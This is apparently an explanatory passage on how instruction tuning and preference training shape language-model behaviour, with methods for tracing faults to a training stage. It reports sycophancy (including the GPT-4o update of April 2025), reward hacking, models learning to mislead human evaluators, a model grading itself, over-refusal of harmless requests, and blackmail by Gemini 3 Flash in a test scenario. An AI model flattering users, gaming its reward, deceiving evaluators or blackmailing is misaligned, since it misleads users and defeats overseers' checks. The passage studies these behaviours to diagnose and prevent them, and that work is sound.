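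Developers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and distrust answers on which they disagree. Suppose three reward models give one answer scores of 9, 9 and 0, and all give another answer a 6. The averages are equal, but a developer who uses the lowest score will prefer the second answer. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which such methods help, including one by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, who say in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Reward models trained on the same critique can share its biases. If all three overrate long answers, they will agree, and even the lowest score will be too high.

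### How a preference for agreement grows

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. Unlike over-optimisation, it can occur even if the reward model has learned the critics' preferences perfectly.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy in human preference data. They labeled the answers in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons with a set of features, then fitted a logistic regression to predict which answer people chose. It was right 71.3% of the time on held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With truthfulness and other features held equal, people were more likely to prefer the answer that matched the user's beliefs.

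Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how optimisation enlarges such a preference. Suppose a user makes a false claim, the reference model agrees with it 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 points above every correcting one. The ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5/β), where β is now the weight of the KL penalty. The model then agrees 40% of the time at β = 0.5 and 65% of the time at β = 0.25. If correcting answers scored 0.5 points higher instead, agreement would fall to 8% at β = 0.5.

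The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. At β = 0.5, a model that agreed once in 1,000 attempts would still agree fewer than three times in 1,000 after this training. Strong optimisation can also increase sycophancy if a few agreeing answers score very high, even when correcting answers score higher on average.

To measure how often real reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest, so optimisation can reduce sycophancy when the reward model scores corrections higher.

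They propose penalizing answers that agree with the user when the user's claim is false. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 20%, since the aim is to stop sycophancy from rising, not to remove what was already there. They prove that the right penalty changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The method also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model under training may learn to endorse a claim in ways the detector misses.

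Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the problem is worse when the same person writes a prompt and judges the answers, because people may favour answers that share their own misconceptions. If they are right, having someone else judge the answers should help.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect this kind of critique. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added these ratings as a further reward signal. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

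OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals at once, and the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". In an invented example, the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above flattery, while user ratings score it 2 points below. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the correction scores 0.4 points higher than flattery overall. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points lower, and training starts to favour flattery.

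OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but the company measured this partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of critique it had just added to the reward. Whatever behaviour the reward had taught would therefore tend to score well. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the new version.

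Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when its measurements look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without the new signal.

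### How general the preference is

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons and found a weaker preference for agreement than the usual explanation suggests. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other 10.6 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which includes annotators from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

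Some of this preference is harmless because users are often right, but it is worrying when they are wrong. On false moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answers. *ELEPHANT* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, finds a similarly mixed pattern in 1,404 requests for personal advice. Preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

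Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative annotators and checking the balance of the data before training. A developer could, for instance, give more weight to pairs in which the preferred answer points out the user's mistake. The researchers didn't train a model on rebalanced data, so how much this would help is unknown.

A sycophancy test should also include the information a deployed assistant has about its users. In one study, placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models.

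### Would better demonstrations have prevented sycophancy?

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three families of open models, with three tests. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The opinion test counts how often it sides with the user's stated views, and ELEPHANT counts how often it flatters or avoids challenging someone who asks for advice. Higher numbers mean more sycophancy.

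| Test and model | Base | Instruction-tuned | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
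| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After instruction tuning, the models already had sycophancy scores at least 92% as high as their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Olmo 3's score on the opinion test rose most in the last stage, which used verifiable rewards.

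The 92% figure sometimes understates the role of preference training. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on the opinion test, so a large part of each score doesn't reflect sycophancy. Tülu 3's score rose 19.9 points between the base model and the end of preference training, and preference training contributed 7.2 of those points, more than a third.

Some of the sycophancy in the demonstrations may come from critique. Other companies' models wrote many of the answers, and those models had already been through preference training. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the companies don't publish their training data.

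In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguish between following an answer suggested in the prompt and giving up a correct answer when challenged, which other studies often combine. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even base models shifted towards a suggested answer, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But the base models they could test mostly kept their answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every later version gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. In Tülu 3, this was most frequent straight after instruction tuning and fell after DPO, while in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage.

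Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. Later training makes models much more confident, so a suggestion may shift the probabilities as much as before without changing the final answer. A developer who sees fewer changed answers may conclude that the model has become less suggestible when it has only become more confident, including in its mistakes.

Demonstrations in which the assistant keeps a correct answer under pressure, or politely corrects a false claim, should therefore help. They reduce how often the model agrees with users before the critique stage begins, and in Shapira and colleagues' formula a very low starting rate leaves little for that stage to amplify. They wouldn't protect a model indefinitely from a reward that favours flattery, as the reward from the GPT-4o ratings probably did.

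### Answers that convince without being correct

A critic can reward only what it notices. In an early robotics experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, people judged clips of a robot hand, and the hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it. Similarly, a language model can get a higher score by making its errors harder to see.

Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) on two tasks whose answers a program could check: questions about long passages (QuALITY) and programming problems (APPS). They recruited expert evaluators from Upwork and universities to judge answers from the same model before and after RLHF, then compared these verdicts with the correct ones.

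The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept as correct, measures this failure most directly. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in which questions it failed wouldn't distort the comparison. As a hypothetical example, suppose both versions fail the same 40 questions out of 100, and evaluators accept 16 of the wrong answers before training and 24 afterwards. The false positive rate rises from 40% to 60% because they accept eight more wrong answers, although the model is correct no more often. Wen and colleagues report that RLHF made the model more misleading on both tasks.

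The sign of this failure is therefore that approval rises faster than correctness. A developer can look for it by including some questions with known answers among those that people judge, and tracking how often they approve wrong answers (the false positive rate) throughout training. More labels from the same evaluators would not help, because those evaluators would approve the same errors. Gao and colleagues treat the gold model's judgement as the truth, so their curves don't show this failure.

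The remedy is to help the critic find errors. Contractors caught more bugs with CriticGPT than alone, and Gunjal and colleagues got better medical answers when the critic had a reference answer for comparison. A critic of code can also run tests. But reference answers can be wrong or incomplete, and code that passes every test can still fail in an untested case.

Better demonstrations would only partly prevent this failure. Accurate ones raise the share of answers that are correct before critique starts, but critique can still reward persuasive errors among the rest. Demonstrations can also cause this problem directly, as they did when Gudibande and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT. For tasks where people can't reliably spot mistakes, demonstrations need checking as carefully as critique does.

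### Length and layout

People often prefer longer answers because they contain more information. A reward model trained on those choices may learn to reward length itself, and the language model can then raise its score by adding words. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. A reward model can learn to reward headings, lists and a confident tone in the same way.

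Training may be rewarding length if answers grow longer as their scores rise and their advantage shrinks when a developer compares answers of equal length. The advantage shrank in this way for the summaries in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

Rafailov and colleagues found that subtracting a penalty for length didn't cure over-optimisation in DPO and similar methods. The penalty changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence, but win rates still fell with further training, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. Presumably the model learned other shortcuts. They also found that smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. A tight KL limit therefore doesn't reliably prevent this reliance, even though it limits over-optimisation in general.

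Correcting the preference data deals with the cause more directly. A developer can add pairs in which the shorter answer is better, or ask critics to compare answers of similar length. But longer answers are often better, and removing all effect of length would penalise answers that need more detail. Changing the critique also won't fix any length bias that comes from the training algorithm, such as the bias standard GRPO adds through the way it averages the loss.

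Short demonstrations, like those InstructGPT's contractors wrote, give the model a better starting point. But they don't change which answers the reward model scores highly, so continued optimisation can still lengthen the answers.

### Rubrics that ask for the wrong thing

A rubric makes the critic's standards explicit, but a model can meet every criterion and still give a bad answer. For instance, an answer that suggests a dangerous dose can still get full marks under the three-item rubric about ibuprofen and warfarin, because no criterion covers the dose.

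Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a less obvious version of this problem. They had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each quality, they also made an opposite rubric that played it down. They then used GRPO to train copies of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, each with a different rubric.

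After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show these qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The rate was higher for the first group in all 20 pairs, and supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points. The average gap was 0.3 points after 10 steps and 1.7 after 500, so it was still growing. Models trained on a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately in 37.9% of tests, so emphasising the qualities added about 2 points.

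The researchers chose qualities likely to produce this effect. With 20 qualities chosen at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but not how often rubrics do so in practice.

A model can also exploit the critic that applies the rubric, as happened when Dash and colleagues let a model grade itself without safeguards. That training would have failed even with a perfect rubric.

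Before training, a developer can test a rubric on pairs of answers whose correct ranking is already known, such as a tactful correction and a flattering agreement. If the flattering answer scores higher, the rubric needs rewriting. During training, the developer should have a different critic grade the answers for qualities the rubric leaves out. Both checks depend on someone thinking of the right quality to test, and a rubric with many more criteria takes more work to review and apply.

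Better demonstrations would not have corrected these rubrics, and Llama 3.2 had already been instruction-tuned before the experiment began. Demonstrations are still useful for testing a rubric. If an expert's careful answer scores below one the expert would reject, the developer has found the fault before training begins.

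## Testing which stage changed what

A developer can't tell from a finished assistant's answers alone which stage of training caused a habit. If the assistant refuses too many requests, the demonstrations may have contained too many refusals, or the critics may have preferred caution. To find out, the developer can save a copy of the model after each stage, run the same tests on each copy, and then retrain with one thing changed.

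### Comparing checkpoints

The test needs at least three checkpoints: the base model, the instruction-tuned model and the final model. The developer gives all three the same prompts, samples several answers to each with the same settings, and measures the behaviour in question. Suppose the base model refuses 2% of harmless requests, the instruction-tuned model 30% and the final model 36%. Most of the increase happened during instruction tuning, and the critique stage added the other 6 percentage points.

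The middle checkpoint has to be the one from which the critique stage started. OpenAI's published scores for InstructGPT don't meet this condition, because the instruction-tuned model in that comparison was trained for more passes over the demonstrations than the one the critique stage started from. Base models may also not answer the question at all. A short cue such as "Response:" helps, but it makes their prompts slightly different from those given to the later checkpoints. The developer can give the later checkpoints the cue too and see whether it changes their answers.

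Checkpoints show when a behaviour changed but not why, because instruction tuning introduces new prompts, answers and formatting at once. To find the cause, the developer has to change one stage's data and retrain, keeping everything else the same. If both stages may be responsible, it's worth training all four combinations of their old and new data. Suppose new demonstrations alone cut refusals from 36% to 26%, and new preference pairs alone cut them to 31%. Using both might cut refusals to 8%, a drop of 28 points rather than the 15 suggested by adding the separate results, because either old dataset could sustain many of the refusals after the other was replaced.

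Comparing unrelated models gives much weaker evidence than comparing checkpoints of one model, which share the same size, design and pretraining. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open-weight models by asking which of two objects was more like a third. The instruction-tuned models' judgements were closer to people's. But the models also differed in size, design and pretraining, and a regression can adjust only for recorded differences.

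### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose judges compare two checkpoints on 400 prompts and prefer the final model's answer 220 times, or 55%. The standard error is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 400) = 0.025

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 50% to 60%. The final model may be clearly better or hardly better at all. With 1,600 comparisons, the same win rate would give an interval of about 53% to 57%. If the true rate is 55%, a developer needs roughly 780 comparisons for a four in five chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss.

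Using the same prompts for every checkpoint makes differences easier to detect. In the refusal example, the rate rose from 30% to 36%. If the developer had tested each checkpoint on a different set of 400 prompts, the interval for the 6-point rise would run from −0.5 to 12.5 points. With shared prompts, the developer can count the prompts on which the checkpoints differed. If the final model newly refused 30 prompts and stopped refusing 6, the rise is still 6 points, but the interval narrows to run from 3.1 to 8.9 points.

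These formulas treat each prompt as independent evidence. Five answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so 400 prompts with five answers each provide less evidence than 2,000 prompts with one answer each. The intervals also exclude variation between training runs. Two runs on the same data with different random seeds can produce somewhat different models, and measuring that variation requires repeating the training.

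### An evaluator that wasn't the critic

Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct an evaluator's bias. If a judge's preference for long answers gives one of two equally good models a 55% win rate, 40,000 comparisons will produce a narrow confidence interval around 55% instead of 50%. The critic that supplied the reward is an especially poor judge because the model has trained on that critic's preferences, including its mistakes.

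A judge that wasn't the critic can also be biased if it is closely related to models that helped produce the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, GPT-4.1-mini rated Olmo 3's answers on tasks with no fixed solution. Some of Olmo 3 Instruct's demonstrations came from GPT-4.1, and GPT models had judged some of its preference pairs. The ratings may therefore favour Instruct because its answers resemble GPT-4.1's. Human labels on a sample, or a judge from another model family, would show whether they do.

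### When models acquire their positions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used checkpoints to find out when positions on contested subjects appear in models' answers. They started with base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). They used 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions, such as whether to "close the gates and stop immigration", came from PRISM, a dataset whose contributors live in 75 countries.

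At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over the topic. They use *drift magnitude* for the change in an average during a training stage, so a magnitude of 0.38 means a rise of 38 percentage points. *Drift time* is the share of the stage's training steps before the average comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point.

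Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o to 93% of 25,000 answers. The second check matters more here because OpenAI's models had written the answers in both instruction sets, and Gemini comes from another company.

One training set was the English part of WildChat, about 256,000 examples from users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and the other was Alpaca, about 47,000 examples. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised neutral answers about immigration by 0.38, and the rise was essentially complete within the first 9% of training. The researchers saved a checkpoint only every 500 of roughly 6,000 steps, so this was about the first checkpoint they could have tested, and the change may have come sooner. Training on Alpaca raised neutral answers by only 0.01 and supportive ones by 0.15.

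The models had learned positions already in the data. Of the WildChat examples on related subjects, 72.3% were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Neither dataset is meant to teach political views. A developer who picks one for its general usefulness also gets its positions, probably without having checked them first.

### Is "minimal" the right word?

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with PPO, DPO or SimPO on two public sets of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using 60,908 pairs from each. They report that this caused "minimal to no value drift". Their own figures for UltraFeedback are:

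| Topic and position | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion, neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration, support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration, neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate action, support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action, neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Several of these shifts are too large to call minimal. SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, nearly twice the 0.15 that the researchers cite as an effect of instruction tuning on Alpaca. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a shift that large, though it could easily explain one of 0.05. Even if each of a topic's 50 questions counted as a single yes-or-no answer, and the two checkpoints had answered different questions, the margin of error would be at most about 0.20.

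Neutral answers became less common in all nine combinations of topic and method, possibly because critics who reward helpfulness penalise refusals. The researchers found that 62% of a sample of WildChat's neutral answers were refusals. They also treat short drift times as a sign that little changed, but a short drift time only means that the change came early. In instruction tuning, they read the same measurement as a sign of rapid change.

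Preference training moved positions less than instruction tuning on WildChat did, sometimes by a fair amount. The researchers attribute the smaller effect to a low *value gap*, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually express similar positions and differ mainly in length, tone or style.

To test the explanation, the researchers changed the preference pairs. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then made two versions of the dataset. The first always labeled the supporting answer as preferred, and the second reversed the labels. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama that had trained on WildChat, DPO on the first version raised support for immigration by 0.53, and DPO on the second raised opposition by 0.46. So preference training can move a model's positions a long way when the two answers in each pair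 take opposite sides.

The comparison between the three methods is less reliable. SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.15 and PPO left it unchanged, which the researchers attribute to the loss functions. But they ran DPO at 20 times the learning rate of the other two, so larger steps may account for some of its effect. Their claim that PPO mostly preserves a model's positions also conflicts with their results for models trained on Alpaca, where PPO on the reversed pairs raised opposition to progressive economic policies by 0.54, compared with 0.31 for DPO. The paper also reports identical drift magnitudes for a Llama and a Qwen model on every topic. At least one set must be wrong, so those figures need checking too.

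### What a stated position says about values

Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as its average stance, so measuring that stance measures the value by definition. In the ordinary sense of the word, a value should also affect what a model does. A model might reply neutrally when asked about immigration but still slant a summary of an immigration bill. The test covers only direct questions, with answers of up to 256 tokens, so it would not detect that slant.

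The neutral category also mixes two kinds of behaviour. In WildChat, 62% of the sampled neutral answers were refusals and 38% discussed both sides. A model that learns to refuse hasn't necessarily become more balanced, so a developer would want to count the two separately.

Supportive answers are ambiguous too, because a model may agree with whatever a question seems to favour. The researchers reduce this problem by classifying each answer by its stance on the topic, so a "yes" to stopping immigration counts as opposition to immigration. A stricter test would ask every question in both directions, since a model with a settled position should answer yes to one version and no to the other, while an agreeable one would answer yes to both. It would also help to check whether the model takes the same position when it drafts a letter or chooses between two policies.

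### Swapping the answers and keeping the prompts

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 post, describes a test of what the later stages add. The company's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only instruction tuning, using Gemini's usual data. They then compared these models with the released ones on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task that offered a chance to cheat. The results were very similar, which surprised the team.

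Pretraining and instruction tuning were enough to produce most of the behaviour tested in these two models. The team doesn't extend the finding to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini. Critique may still have influenced the two models indirectly, through demonstrations from teacher models that had been trained with it.

Even when a trait comes from the demonstrations, deleting the examples that show it often doesn't remove it. Google DeepMind's follow-up paper, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, explains why by studying three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model sometimes doubted that the year was 2026, sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressed distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong.

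The team took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's demonstrations and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, each time with a different teacher's answers. The blackmail and the doubts about the date appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers. They largely disappeared with Olmo 3's original answers or answers from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. Since the prompts were the same, the answers must have caused the difference. The expressions of distress hardly depended on the teacher but fell when the team used Olmo's prompts instead of Gemini's, so that trait has a different source.

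The team then tested which answers mattered. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Using Olmo's answers for just those prompts, and Gemini's for the rest, removed the doubts about the date. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to role-play. Apparently, the model still learns the behavior from related examples when these are missing, whereas a replacement answer teaches it a different behavior.

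A developer who deletes suspect demonstrations and sees no change could therefore be wrong to conclude that they were harmless. Swapping the answers is the better test, and it also keeps the number and mix of prompts constant. Replacing Olmo's answers with Gemini's on only 89 safety prompts, fewer than 1% of the total, made blackmail more common, though the blackmail result was noisy. The post presents these results as preliminary.

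### Which stage makes answers more alike

Users often notice that an assistant gives much the same answer every time. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF made answers less varied, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that instruction tuning and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and of its complete answers.

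Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras measured the loss of variety stage by stage in their 2026 study of Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 13 checkpoints, on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to stories. They used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured variety as the average distance between these lists. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety. RL-Zero is a set of models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

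| Model | By the end of instruction tuning | During DPO | During reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No such stage | No such stage | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct row is easy to misread because its instruction tuning started from the instruction-tuned Think model, which had already fallen to 38% of the original variety. The Instruct demonstrations raised variety to 62%, and DPO then removed nearly all of that gain.

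Karouzos and colleagues think the main reason is the number of teachers. Two models wrote the Think demonstrations, while the Instruct answers came from more sources. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ in their prompts and format, and training on them started from different models. Training one base model on the same prompts, with answers from two teachers in one run and six in another, would show whether the number of teachers is responsible.

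The researchers did rule out one alternative explanation, that Think's written reasoning steered all 16 attempts to similar answers. When they made Think skip the reasoning, its accuracy fell, by 18% on GSM8K, but its final answers were just as alike on nearly every task. The change is in the model's weights, so switching off the reasoning won't bring the variety back.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. On GSM8K, about 8.5 of the base model's 16 answers were correct, compared with about 15 of Think's, and wrong answers to a maths problem can differ in many more ways than right ones. The researchers therefore measured variety again among correct answers only. On IFEval, the test of precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 57 to 64% in mathematics and less than 10% on HumanEval, a programming test. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*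 (2025) reports that preference-tuned models produce more variety than others among high-quality answers.

Whether the remaining loss of variety matters depends on the task. Simple arithmetic doesn't need varied answers, although variety helps when a developer samples many answers and takes a vote. Voting raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. For stories, the number of effectively different stories among the 16 sampled fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet the judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept its variety in stories but won only about half of its comparisons with the base model.

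A developer should also check whether the model can still give other answers on request. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) treats the narrowing of a model's default answers and the loss of "in-context steerability" as separate problems. A model that always defends the same policy by default, but can argue well for another when asked, has lost less than one that can't argue well for any other policy.

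### Separating style from content

When a model gets worse at a skill after instruction tuning, it may seem to have lost knowledge when the cause is the teacher's wording. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen, using a simple classifier instead of a language model. The classifier chooses between two meanings and can express each in several ways, just as "4" and "four" express the same answer. The teacher is always right but prefers some expressions to others.

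The classifier scores each expression by adding a bonus or penalty for its style to a score for its meaning, then picks the expression with the highest total. Suppose the right meaning scores 1.0 and the wrong one 0.5. If the styles of the right meaning add or subtract 0.1, its best expression scores 1.1. If those of the wrong meaning add or subtract 0.8, its best expression scores 1.3, so the classifier picks it even though it rates the right meaning higher on average.

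Liang and colleagues prove that supervised training on a new task can cause such errors on an old one, even when every demonstration is correct. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the meaning doesn't cause them if the model starts with no preference between styles. The proof requires further conditions, including a teacher whose style preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other, and it doesn't show that this happens in a real assistant.

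To test whether the wording of the demonstrations made a model lose an old skill, a developer can rewrite them in varied wording, check that their content hasn't changed, and retrain from the same base model. If the skill survives, the wording caused the loss. Karan and colleagues' results with rewritten solutions also suggest that wording is the cause, though their rewriting made the answers more like the model's own as well as changing the teacher's style.

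### Where to look first

The table shows where to start looking for the cause of common faults. If the checkpoints show that a fault appeared in another stage, the developer should rely on the checkpoints over the table. Each experiment also needs a control run that starts from the same checkpoint and uses the original data.

| Symptom in the finished model | Stage to inspect first | Experiment that would confirm it |
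|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests or has a teacher's odd habits | Instruction tuning | Keep the prompts, swap in another teacher's answers and retrain |
| Gets facts wrong that the base model knew | Instruction tuning | Leave out facts the base model didn't know, or stop training earlier |
| Gives nearly the same answer every time | Instruction tuning, then DPO | Use more teachers for the same prompts, and measure variety among correct answers |
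| Agrees with users' false claims | Instruction tuning, then critique | Train all four combinations of old and corrected demonstrations and pairs |
| Writes long answers that lose their advantage at equal length | Critique | Retrain the reward model on pairs of similar length |
| Scores better with the reward model but worse with independent judges | Critique | Repeat the stage with a reward model trained on fresh labels |
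| Has lost a skill that the training data didn't cover | The first stage after which the score falls | Repeat that stage on correct answers freshly sampled from the model itself |
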